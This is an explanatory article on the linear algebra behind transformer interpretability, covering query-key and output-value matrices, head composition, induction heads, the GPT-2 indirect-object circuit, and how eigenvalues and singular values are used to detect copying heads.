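# Linear algebra for transformer interpretability: eigenvalues, matrix decompositions and the low-rank structure of attention

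## How does an attention head become two low-rank matrices?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost all large language models. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next fragment. Its learned parameters, called weights, are stored in matrices. Mechanistic interpretability tries to use these weights, and the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, to work out what the network computes. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. All but one step in a head is matrix multiplication, so the tools of linear algebra apply directly. Eigenvalues, singular values and products of weight matrices can suggest what a head does, or which other heads' outputs it uses, without running the model.

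Most of this work starts from algebra in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which showed that a head's four weight matrices matter only through two products. The paper did not present the algebra as new. The rewritten form is meant for interpreting a model, and nobody would run a model in it, because it wastes a great deal of arithmetic.

### From text to vectors and back

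A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. We can write a token as a column vector t with about 50,000 entries, all zero except for a 1 in that token's position. The embedding matrix W_E has one column per vocabulary token, so the product W_E t is that token's column, a list of d_model numbers. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version, d_model is 768.

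That list is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector x_i that the model holds at each token position i. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers say a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies x_i by a matrix and "writes" to it when it adds its output. At the end, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token, turns the final vector into 50,000 scores called logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

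GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. In each layer, the heads are followed by a feed-forward network that applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. A head's label usually gives its layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

The derivation below leaves out biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying. They can be folded into the weights by giving the stream one extra dimension that always equals 1. Like Elhage and colleagues, we also leave out layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer, although this is a larger simplification.

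### Attention scores need only one matrix

Three of a head's matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, have d_head rows and d_model columns: 64 by 768 in GPT-2 small. The fourth, W_O, is 768 by 64. To settle how much position i should take from position j, the head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i and a key k_j = W_K x_j, each a list of 64 numbers, and takes their dot product:

score(i, j) = q_i^T k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j

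The model divides this by the square root of d_head (8 here) and applies softmax across all positions j up to and including i. The results are the attention weights a_ij, which are positive and sum to 1 for each i. Softmax is the only step in a head that is not a matrix multiplication.

In the last expression, x_i and x_j are inputs to the head, which contributes only W_Q^T W_K, the query-key matrix W_QK. This matrix takes two residual-stream vectors and returns a number, the score. The left vector belongs to the position doing the attending and the right vector to the position it may attend to. Swapping them generally gives a different score.

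W_QK is a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but its rank is at most 64. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can take. Multiplying x_j by W_K gives 64 numbers, and multiplying the result by W_Q^T adds up 64 fixed columns weighted by those numbers, so every output is a combination of the same 64 columns. W_QK therefore maps at least 704 independent directions in the stream to zero, and adding any amount of one of them to x_j doesn't change any score in that head. W_Q and W_K together have 98,304 entries, a sixth as many as W_QK.

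### So does everything the head writes

Given the attention weights, textbooks describe the rest of a head in three steps. It computes a value v_j = W_V x_j for every position, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by W_O. Since each a_ij is a plain number, W_O can move inside the sum:

output_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j

So the value and output matrices affect the head's output only through their product W_O W_V, the output-value matrix W_OV. This matrix is also 768 by 768, and its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through the 64 numbers of a value.

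The heads in a layer work separately and their outputs add. Actual code stacks the averaged values of all 12 heads into one list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a single large output matrix. This gives the same result as splitting the matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns, multiplying each block by its own head's values, and adding the products.

W_QK, together with softmax, determines which positions a head reads from, and W_OV determines how the head transforms what it reads. So if two positions attend to the same earlier token with the same weight, they receive the same contribution from it, even if they differ in other ways.

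### The coordinates inside a head mean nothing

One might hope to interpret the 64 query coordinates one at a time. The algebra rules this out. Take any invertible 64 by 64 matrix A, replace W_Q by A W_Q, and replace W_K by A^-T W_K, where A^-T is the inverse of the transpose of A. Then

(A W_Q)^T (A^-T W_K) = W_Q^T A^T A^-T W_K = W_Q^T W_K

Different queries and keys can produce the same attention scores. The simplest example is doubling all the queries and halving all the keys. Similarly, for any invertible matrix B, replacing W_V with B W_V and W_O with W_O B^-1 leaves the head's output unchanged. Biases do not remove this freedom, since, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out, transforming the query and key biases along with the weights also leaves every score unchanged.

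The same is true of lengths and angles, though this is less obvious and causes more trouble in practice. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys based on how similar their angles are. KeyDiff can discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that the method works, but they argue that the angles used to explain it are not properties of the computation they are supposed to explain. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes a related problem with gradients. Scaling queries up and keys down by the same factor makes the query gradients smaller and the key gradients larger, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change even when the model's function does not.

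Training still produces one particular W_Q and W_K, and Yao and colleagues grant that their geometry is a fact about the trained model. But a general claim about key geometry needs evidence that the geometry comes out the same across training runs, which they say people rarely provide. Working with W_QK avoids this particular requirement.

A layer's outputs essentially determine the two products of each head. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proved that if two attention layers give the same output on every input of every length, they differ only in the order of their heads and by changes of basis of the kind just described. The proof requires W_QK and W_OV to have the full rank that the head size allows, and the heads within a layer to have different query-key matrices. Randomly chosen weights meet both conditions with probability 1.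 The second condition is needed because two heads with the same W_QK have the same attention weights, so only the sum of their output-value matrices matters, and any amount can be shifted from one to the other. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses this fact to split one head into two that share its output in any proportion.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, extended the result to models that encode position. Position vectors added to the embedding, as in GPT-2, only shift the head's input, so they don't restrict the choice of A. The rotary scheme in most newer models puts a rotation between query and key, which allows far fewer choices of A. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, compares this to physics, where a theory often has fewer observable quantities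 than parameters. In one GPT-2 small head, W_Q and W_K together have 98,304 entries, and subtracting the 4,096 entries of A leaves 94,208 independent parameters.

The product of a 768 by 64 matrix and a 64 by 768 matrix is a sum of 64 rank-one terms. Here, each term pairs one row of W_Q with the matching row of W_K. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, call these pairs subheads and find that the two members of a pair tend to be related in meaning. But these pairs aren't unique, because a different A gives 64 different pairs with the same sum. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms at right angles to each other. It is useful here largely because it depends only on the product, not on A.

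### Token-level matrices

Going over to W_QK removes the arbitrary coordinates inside the head, but the stream has arbitrary coordinates of its own. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same model. (With layer normalisation this takes some rearranging of weights first.) So the entry in row 3, column 517 of W_QK is no more meaningful than the third coordinate of a query. Tokens, on the other hand, do have a fixed meaning. Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding gives two token-level matrices per head:

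- W_E^T W_QK W_E, whose entry for tokens a and b is the score when a attends to b.
- W_U W_OV W_E, whose entry for tokens c and b is how much full attention to b adds to the logit of c.

Each matrix is about 50,000 by 50,000, so its 2.5 billion entries would take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Nobody needs to build one, because the rank is still at most 64 and two thin factors with 6.4 million numbers between them hold the same information.

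In a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layer, these tables describe a head completely except for position, so we can look up what it does. Elhage and colleagues found heads that deal with a quirk of the tokeniser. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. At the token "R", such a head attends back to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". They call this pattern a skip-trigram because it involves an earlier token, the present token and the next one.

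"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also describes errors that follow from the split into two matrices. A head that uses an earlier "keep" to promote both "in mind" and "at bay" must also promote "in bay" and "at mind". The present token ("in" or "at") affects only how much attention "keep" receives. Which next tokens the head promotes depends on "keep" alone, so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" in either case.

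The entries in a row of the query-key table are meaningful only relative to each other, because adding a constant to all of one query's scores doesn't change the softmax result. If the row for "cat" has a 5 and the row for "the" has a 3, we can't tell from those scores which of the two attends more strongly. Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to normalise the rows.

In a deeper model, the residual stream at layer 9 is no longer just a token embedding, so the tables are only approximate. Dar and colleagues still applied the method to GPT-2 medium, arguing that every layer's weights should be interpretable in terms of vocabulary because every layer adds to the same stream. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which makes the projection convenient. The algebra requires a right inverse of that matrix, but they used its transpose because people read only the few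 largest entries of a projected vector, and with the standard pseudo-inverse those entries represented the vector badly. The transpose is a reasonable choice for a reading aid, but the algebraic identity no longer holds.

### Freezing the attention pattern

Softmax still stands between the tokens and a fully linear description. Elhage and colleagues get round it by running the model twice on the same text. The first run records every attention weight. The second run uses the recorded weights as fixed numbers, and what remains in an attention-only model is linear in the tokens. For one layer:

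logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_heads Σ_j a_ij W_U W_OV W_E t_j

The first term runs straight from embedding to unembedding. It depends only on the current token, so it can contribute only statistics about adjacent pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term corresponds to one head and one source token. Additional layers add terms for paths that pass through two or more heads.

This carries over only partly to a real model. Layer normalisation is linear apart from one scaling factor per vector, which can be frozen as well. Feed-forward layers are the main obstacle. They contain a nonlinear function, so a path through one is no longer a product of matrices, and they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Freezing also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. That depends on W_QK and on what earlier layers have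 added to the vectors on either side of it.

### How one head feeds another

Suppose head 1 sits in an earlier layer than head 2. At position i, head 1 has added W_OV(1) y_i to the stream, where y_i is the attention-weighted average of the vectors it read. Leave out all other heads. Then head 2 computes its score from two sums:

(x_i + W_OV(1) y_i)^T W_QK(2) (x_j + W_OV(1) y_j)

Multiplying out gives one term without head 1, a term for each side on which head 1 appears, and a term where it appears on both. Together with the effect on what head 2 moves, this yields three kinds of composition, each with its own matrix:

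- Query composition, W_OV(1)^T W_QK(2): what head 1 wrote at the attending position changes what head 2 matches there.
- Key composition, W_QK(2) W_OV(1): what head 1 wrote at the source position changes whether head 2 attends to it.
- Value composition, W_OV(2) W_OV(1): head 2 picks up what head 1 wrote and carries it on.

Composition through queries or keys changes head 2's attention pattern, and this effect can't be reduced to anything simpler. Value composition is simpler because the two heads act as one "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose output-value matrix is the product of their output-value matrices.

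A product of this kind is zero when head 2 reads from none of the directions that head 1 writes to. The stream of GPT-2 small has room for only 12 non-overlapping subspaces of 64 dimensions, but 144 heads and the feed-forward layers share it. Nearly all pairs of heads must therefore overlap somewhat, so a non-zero product by itself is weak evidence that two heads work together. The usual measure, the composition score, accounts for this by comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. The model has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, with three routes for each pair, which helps explain why people want a test that needs only the weights.

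Elhage and colleagues used frozen attention patterns to check whether value composition mattered in a small two-layer model. They recorded the attention weights, then reran the model several times with those weights fixed, each time giving the heads only the outputs saved from the previous run. This adds single-head paths first and then two-head paths, and the change in prediction error measures how much each group contributes. The two-head paths, or virtual heads, contributed little, though Elhage and colleagues guessed that they would matter more in larger models.

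### Induction heads

In the same two-layer models, composition served mainly to build induction heads, which have since become the standard example in the field. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head raises the probability of B. This mechanism requires two heads in different layers.

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends one step back and writes a transformed copy of A into the stream. The position of B now carries information about both tokens.
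2. When A turns up again, the induction head in the later layer forms a query from it. At the position of B the key includes the copy of A, so the two match and the head attends there. This is key composition.
3. The induction head's output-value matrix acts on B, the token at the position it attends to, and raises the logit of B.

Without the shift in the first step, the head could find the earlier A but not the token after it. If A has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

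The matrix W_E^T W_QK(2) W_OV(1) W_E gives the attention score that a token receives based on the token before it. This account predicts that the matrix should favour matches of a token with itself, and that W_U W_OV(2) W_E should raise the logit of its input token. It also predicts that the heads should work on random tokens, where the statistics of English can't help. Elhage and colleagues tested this by feeding the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places.

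*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a large part in how big models pick up patterns from a prompt, while acknowledging that the earlier definition was vague. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested their importance by setting the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The weights behind induction heads can also be simple. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters in a simplified version of the task and architecture, and found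 that 3 of those dimensions account for the head's appearance.

### The indirect object task

The other standard test case comes from a real model, GPT-2 small, where methods are harder to test than in toy models. In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence names two people and then says that one gives something to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. After "Mary and John were at the shop, and John handed a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads. In outline, the circuit detects that "John" occurs twice, suppresses attention to "John", and copies the remaining name.

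| Class | Heads | Attends from, to | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after first "John", to first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 (weaker: 0.10) | second "John", to first "John" | values of the inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 (weaker: 5.8, 5.9) | second "John", to the word after first "John" | values of the inhibition heads |
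| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word, to second "John" | queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word, to "Mary" | logits, raising "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word, to the names | logits, lowering "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies | logits, mainly when the name movers are missing |

All three kinds of composition occur here at known places, which makes this a useful test case for methods that work from weights. The three weaker heads in the table act mainly through the inhibition heads' keys. Value composition is central here, although it was negligible in the two-layer toy model.

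The evidence for these links came from path patching, which intervenes on the running model, and not from the model's weights. Path patching runs the model on the original sentence but changes the input to one chosen receiver (say, the queries of the name movers). It replaces one chosen sender's contribution to that input with what the sender would have written on a different sentence, with three unrelated names. It holds all other heads fixed while computing the receiver's input, then runs the rest of the model. If the logit of "Mary" now exceeds that of "John" by much less, the link carried information the task needs.

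One head can pass another a position as well as a word. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the output of the inhibition heads, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid, and the position signal had more than twice the effect. The induction heads here help identify the position of the first "John" rather than predict the next token. A token-by-token table would be a poor place to look for either the position signal or this role of the induction heads. Even for the name movers, which do copy names, Wang and colleagues tested W_OV on the stream after the first feed-forward layer rather than on the raw embedding. When they multiplied that stream by W_OV and then by the unembedding, the input name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head.

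GPT-2 small's performance on the task depends on how it is scored. Wang and colleagues found that the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" in 99.3% of sentences, with an average probability of 49% for the right name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because its test was stricter than ranking the right name above one other name.

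The circuit is an incomplete answer key. Its 26 heads keep 87% of the original lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits when every other head is replaced by its average output. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found some that made the two leads differ by nearly as much as the whole original lead. Removing all three name movers reduced the lead by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. For lack of time, they also did not check the weights of the induction heads, as Elhage and colleagues had done for the toy model. Missing a link in the table therefore counts against a method based on weights, but reporting a link that is not in the table may or may not be an error, since path patching on one kind of sentence could have missed it.

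## What do eigenvalues and singular values each measure?

Methods that work from weights have to reduce an attention head's large matrices to a few numbers or directions that a person can interpret, and most use eigenvalues, singular values or both. Roughly, eigenvalues measure how much a matrix writes along the directions it reads from, and singular values measure how strongly it writes, whatever the direction. A matrix can have large singular values even when all its eigenvalues are zero.

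### Eigenvectors keep their direction

An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a non-zero vector x that M maps to a multiple of itself, so that Mx = λx. The number λ is its eigenvalue. The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* gives the example of the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), which maps (0, 1) to (0, 5) and (1, -2) to (3, -6), so its eigenvalues are 5 and 3.

An n by n matrix M has n eigenvalues if we count repeats and allow complex numbers. If it also has n independent eigenvectors, we can make them the columns of a matrix X, put the eigenvalues in the same order on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, and write M = XΛX^-1, which is called the eigendecomposition. We can then apply M to a vector by writing the vector as a sum of eigenvectors, multiplying each one by its eigenvalue and adding up the results.

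Real matrices often have complex eigenvalues. A quarter turn of the plane leaves no nonzero real vector on its original line, and its eigenvalues are i and -i. A complex pair a ± bi corresponds to a plane that the matrix rotates and scales. Other matrices have too few independent eigenvectors for an eigendecomposition. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has the eigenvalue 0 twice, but its eigenvectors are all multiples of (1, 0).

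Even a full set of eigenvectors usually isn't orthogonal. In the first example, the lines along (0, 1) and (1, -2) are only 27 degrees apart. This makes it easy to misjudge how much of an eigenvector an input contains. The vector (1, 0) is perpendicular to (0, 1), so projecting it onto (0, 1) gives zero. But (1, 0) = (1, -2) + 2(0, 1), so the correct coefficient of (0, 1) is 2. Elhage and colleagues warn about this problem for attention heads. Symmetric matrices avoid it because their eigenvectors can be chosen orthogonal, and their eigenvalues are also real, but W_OV and W_QK are not symmetric in general.

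### Singular vectors come in pairs

The singular value decomposition uses one set of directions for the input and another for the output. Its defining equation is M v_k = σ_k u_k. The v_k are orthogonal to each other and have length 1, and so are the u_k. The singular values σ_k are never negative, and by convention they run from largest to smallest. The matrix is then a sum of rank-one components:

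M = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...

Each component takes the dot product of the input with v_k, multiplies it by σ_k, and outputs the result in the direction u_k. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares a component to a neuron with one input direction and one output direction but no nonlinearity.

To construct the decomposition, let v_1 be the unit vector that M stretches the most, and let σ_1 be the length of M v_1. Then let v_2 be the most-stretched unit vector perpendicular to v_1, and so on. The outputs M v_k are also perpendicular to each other. If M v_1 and M v_2 were not, tilting v_1 slightly towards or away from v_2 would produce a longer output, which is impossible because M v_1 is already the longest. Equivalently, the v_k are eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix M^T M, with eigenvalues σ_k².

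Every matrix has an SVD, including rectangular ones, and every real matrix has a real SVD. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps the direction (1, 1) to (1, 3) and scales lengths along it by √45, about 6.7. It maps the direction (-1, 1) to (-3, 1) and scales lengths by √5, about 2.2. The largest singular value is always at least as large as the absolute value of any eigenvalue. In this example, the largest singular value is about 6.7 and the largest eigenvalue is 5. The SVD and the eigendecomposition coincide only for symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. Driscoll and Braun explain in *Singular value decomposition* that the SVD gives up having one basis for both input and output and gains orthogonality in each.

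The singular values of a matrix are unique, but its singular vectors are not. Flipping the signs of u_k and v_k together leaves the matrix unchanged. If two components have equal singular values, we can also rotate their left and right singular vectors together without changing the matrix. For the same reason, when two singular values are close, a small change to the matrix can change their singular vectors a lot.

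### Input and output in the same space

The equation Mx = λx sets an output equal to a multiple of the input, so both must be in the same space. W_OV has eigenvalues because it maps the residual stream to itself, and W_U W_OV W_E has them because it maps the vocabulary to itself. W_V on its own maps 768 dimensions to 64, so it has singular values but no eigenvalues.

Suppose a head attends to the current position with weight a, and the residual stream vector there is an eigenvector x of W_OV with eigenvalue λ. The head adds aλx, so the stream goes from x to (1 + aλ)x. With a = 1 and λ = -1, the head erases x. Elhage and colleagues saw heads with large negative eigenvalues that mainly attend to the current token, and suggested that these heads may clear space in the stream for later layers.

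Singular values are also meaningful only if length in the stream is meaningful. Rotating the whole stream, which leaves the model's function unchanged, preserves both the eigenvalues and the singular values of W_OV. But if we also stretch some directions, W_OV becomes S W_OV S^-1 for some invertible matrix S. *Eigenvalues and Singular Values* (2013) shows that such a change preserves the eigenvalues but generally alters the singular values.

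The SVD of W_QK turns the attention score into Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j), so u_k and v_k are both reading directions. The head reads along u_k at the attending position and along v_k at the position it may attend to.

### A rank-one matrix by hand

The simplest case is M = u v^T, which maps x to (v · x)u. All its outputs are multiples of u, so an eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue must be a multiple of u as well. Since Mu = (v · u)u, the only possible non-zero eigenvalue is v · u. The only non-zero singular value is the length of u times the length of v. With u = (3, 4):

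| v | Rows of u v^T | Eigenvalue v · u | Singular value | Output for an input along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (9, 12), (12, 16) | 25 | 25 | same direction |
| (4, -3) | (12, -9), (16, -12) | 0 | 25 | perpendicular direction |
| (-3, -4) | (-9, -12), (-12, -16) | -25 | 25 | opposite direction |

All three matrices have the same singular value, so they are equally strong. The eigenvalue divided by the singular value is the cosine of the angle between the direction the matrix reads from and the direction it writes to. A strong head can therefore have eigenvalues near zero. This may well be true of the previous-token head in an induction circuit, because it has to store the earlier token separately from the current one so that later heads don't mix the two.

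With several components, the trace gives an exact link between the two decompositions. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and it equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The trace of u v^T is v · u, so for any square matrix

sum of eigenvalues = trace M = Σ_k σ_k (v_k · u_k)

In the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the two components of the singular value decomposition contribute 6 and 2 to the trace, while the eigenvalues are 5 and 3. Both pairs add up to the trace, 8, but the eigenvalues don't correspond to individual components. They also depend on how much the direction one component writes overlaps with the direction another reads. For a token-level output-value matrix, the trace is the sum of how much each token raises its own logit when a head attends fully to it, which is why people use eigenvalues to look for copying.

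The same textbook chapter has a 4 by 4 example that shows how overlaps between components affect eigenvalues. Its matrix moves coordinate 4 into coordinate 3 with strength 3, coordinate 3 into 2 with strength 2, and coordinate 2 into 1 with strength 1. The singular values are 3, 2, 1 and 0. All four eigenvalues are zero because no path leads from a coordinate back to itself. Adding an entry of 1/60,000 that moves coordinate 1 into coordinate 4 closes the loop and changes the eigenvalues to 0.1, -0.1, 0.1i and -0.1i. Each eigenvalue moves a distance of 0.1, which is 6,000 times the size of the added entry. The first three singular values stay the same, and the fourth becomes 1/60,000.

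When a matrix changes, none of its singular values moves by more than the largest singular value of the change. Eigenvalues can move further, and *Eigenvalues and Singular Values* derives the factor by which they magnify a small change. If x is the eigenvector for λ and y satisfies y^T M = λ y^T, the factor is ‖x‖ ‖y‖ / |y · x|. For u v^T, x is u and y is v, so the factor is the singular value divided by the absolute value of the eigenvalue. The less the reading direction v and the writing direction u overlap, the further a small change can move the eigenvalue. The chapter also gives a 3 by 3 matrix whose largest singular value is 818 and whose eigenvalues, 1, 2 and 3, have magnification factors from 219 to 604.

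### Swapping the factors keeps the eigenvalues

The token-level output-value matrix can be written as AB, where A = W_U W_O is 50,000 by 64 and B = W_V W_E is 64 by 50,000. The reversed product BA has the same non-zero eigenvalues as AB but is only 64 by 64.

To prove this, suppose BAw = λw with w and λ non-zero. Multiplying by A gives AB(Aw) = λ(Aw). Aw can't be zero, because then BAw would be zero too, so Aw is an eigenvector of AB with eigenvalue λ. Exchanging A and B proves the converse. Nakatsukasa (2019), in *The low-rank eigenvalue problem*, also shows that repeated non-zero eigenvalues occur equally often in both products. The remaining eigenvalues of AB, at least 49,936 of them, are zero. If A and B have full rank but BA has a zero eigenvalue, AB lacks a full set of eigenvectors. The middle row of the table is the smallest case.

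AB and BA also have the same trace, since both traces equal the sum of A_ij B_ji over all i and j. Their singular values can differ, and so can their Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries). For example, if A is the column (3, 4) and B is the row (4, -3), then AB is the middle matrix of the table, with Frobenius norm 25, and BA is the single number 0. It is easy to assume that these quantities match, and Elhage and colleagues had to correct a composition diagram because of this mistake.

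By Nakatsukasa's operation counts, forming BA takes about 2Nr² steps, or 410 million with N = 50,000 and r = 64, and finding its eigenvalues takes about 2 million more. Working directly on the large matrix would take about 10^15. Forming A and B takes extra steps, but we can share most of the work across heads because BA is W_V (W_E W_U) W_O, and the 768 by 768 matrix W_E W_U is the same for every head. Leaving out W_E W_U gives W_V W_O, which has the eigenvalues of W_OV itself, so including that matrix is the only difference between computing eigenvalues over the vocabulary and over the residual stream.

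### The SVD of a factored matrix

Since swapping the factors changes the singular values, the SVD needs another shortcut. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025) lists code from an interpretability library that stores A and B separately and works as follows:

1. Take the SVD of each thin factor, A = U_A S_A V_A^T and B = U_B S_B V_B^T.
2. Multiply the inner parts into a 64 by 64 matrix, S_A V_A^T U_B S_B.
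3. Take the SVD of that small matrix, U_m S_m V_m^T.
4. The singular values of AB are those in S_m. Its writing directions are the columns of U_A U_m, and its reading directions are the columns of V_B V_m.

This works because U_A and V_B have orthogonal columns of length 1, so multiplying by them preserves lengths and angles. The same fact explains why the squared Frobenius norm of any matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values. Rotating the input and output turns the matrix into a diagonal matrix of its singular values without changing the sum of its squared entries. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the squared entries sum to 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, and the squared singular values sum to 45 + 5 = 50.

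TransformerLens computes the Frobenius norm of AB from its singular values. If we want only the norm, we can skip the SVD, because the squared norm is the trace of (A^T A)(B B^T), a product of two 64 by 64 matrices. We get this by writing the squared norm as the trace of B^T A^T A B and moving B^T to the end, which doesn't change the trace.

### The best low-rank approximation

If we keep only the first r components of an SVD, no other matrix of rank r or less is closer to the original. This is the Eckart-Young theorem. It holds whether we measure the difference by its largest singular value or by its Frobenius norm. The first error is σ_(r+1), and the second is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values we dropped. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the best rank-one approximation has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The error is √5 by either measure, and the approximation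 keeps 45/50, or 90%, of the squared Frobenius norm.

To prove the result for the first measure, let X be any matrix of rank r. The vectors v_1 to v_(r+1) span r + 1 dimensions, so X maps some unit vector z in their span to zero. M maps every unit vector in that span to a vector of length at least σ_(r+1). Since Xz = 0, (M - X)z equals Mz, so its length is also at least σ_(r+1).

*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* takes the theorem to mean that the components with the largest singular values capture most of what a matrix does, though a footnote on compression specifies that "best" refers to the norm of the remainder. This matters for a trained model because the approximation minimises error in the weights, treating all input directions alike, whereas real inputs favour some directions. Suppose a head has two components with strengths 10 and 1, and its inputs typically have size 0.1 along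 the first reading direction and 5 along the second. The components then produce outputs of size 1 and 5, so the best rank-one approximation, which keeps only the first component, drops the larger output.

We can correct for this if we have a sample of inputs. Let C be the average of x x^T over the sample. Then the average squared error in the output is the squared Frobenius norm of (M - X)C^(1/2), so we should truncate the SVD of M C^(1/2) instead of the SVD of M. This average measures the error in what the head computes directly, but not how that error affects the model's predictions. For instance, a component of W_QK that adds the same amount to every source position's score has no effect after softmax, however large its singular value.

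## Can eigenvalues show that a head copies?

Copying is the easiest head behavior to look for with eigenvalues. When a copying head attends to a token, it raises the logit of that same token, so its output lines up with its input. Elhage and colleagues used this idea to give each head a single score. In their small models, the scores matched what they found by reading the weights directly. But a head can get a perfect score without copying, and most studies of larger models have used other tests.

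### Sets of tokens that promote themselves

Let M = W_U W_OV W_E be a head's token-level output-value matrix. Column b of M lists how much the head adds to each logit when it attends only to token b. Suppose Mx = λx for some positive real λ. The vector x has one entry per vocabulary token, so it describes a weighted mix of tokens, and attending to that mix raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. For example, if x has equal nonzero entries for "Dog" and "dog" and zeros elsewhere, a head that splits its attention evenly between the two tokens adds λ/2 to each of their logits and nothing to the others.

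Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries. Attention weights cannot be negative, so Elhage and colleagues interpret each of these eigenvectors as two opposed sets of tokens, such as singular and plural words. Attending to a token from one set raises the logits of that set and lowers those of the other. A set can be as broad as all plural words or as narrow as the capitalized and lowercase spellings of one word.

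This stretches the meaning of "copying", perhaps usefully. In models slightly larger than the ones in their paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that seem to copy gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens. This helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

### One number per head

The copying statistic divides the sum of a head's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values:

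copying score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive real numbers and -1 if they are all negative. A complex pair a ± bi adds 2a to the numerator and 2√(a² + b²) to the denominator, so rotation moves the score towards zero. With eigenvalues 3 and 1 ± 2i, for example, the score is 5/7.47, or 0.67. Making a head stronger or weaker overall doesn't change its score.

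To judge whether a score is high, we need to compare it with an untrained head's score. Elhage and colleagues compare heads to Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. The eigenvalues of these matrices are as likely to be negative as positive, and many are complex. A head's matrix is a product of several matrices, so the comparison isn't exact, but they found that the eigenvalues of randomly initialised heads had much the same distribution.

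We can estimate how much the score would vary by chance alone. The trace of a 64 by 64 Ginibre matrix with entries of variance 1 has a standard deviation of 8. The eigenvalues spread roughly evenly over a disc of radius 8. Their average distance from the centre is about 16/3, so their absolute values sum to about 341. The score therefore has a standard deviation of about 8/341, or 0.02.

In a one-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were "significantly copying", which matched their inspection of the largest entries in the token-level matrices. The inspection is better evidence than the comparison with random matrices, because training makes heads non-random in many ways, and a head can easily beat the random baseline for reasons other than copying.

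### Induction heads pass two tests at once

The same statistic gives a sharper test of induction heads, because the proposed mechanism predicts positive eigenvalues for two different matrices. If head 1 is the previous-token head and head 2 is the induction head, these matrices are W_U W_OV(2) W_E, which copies tokens, and W_E^T W_QK(2) W_OV(1) W_E, which matches them.

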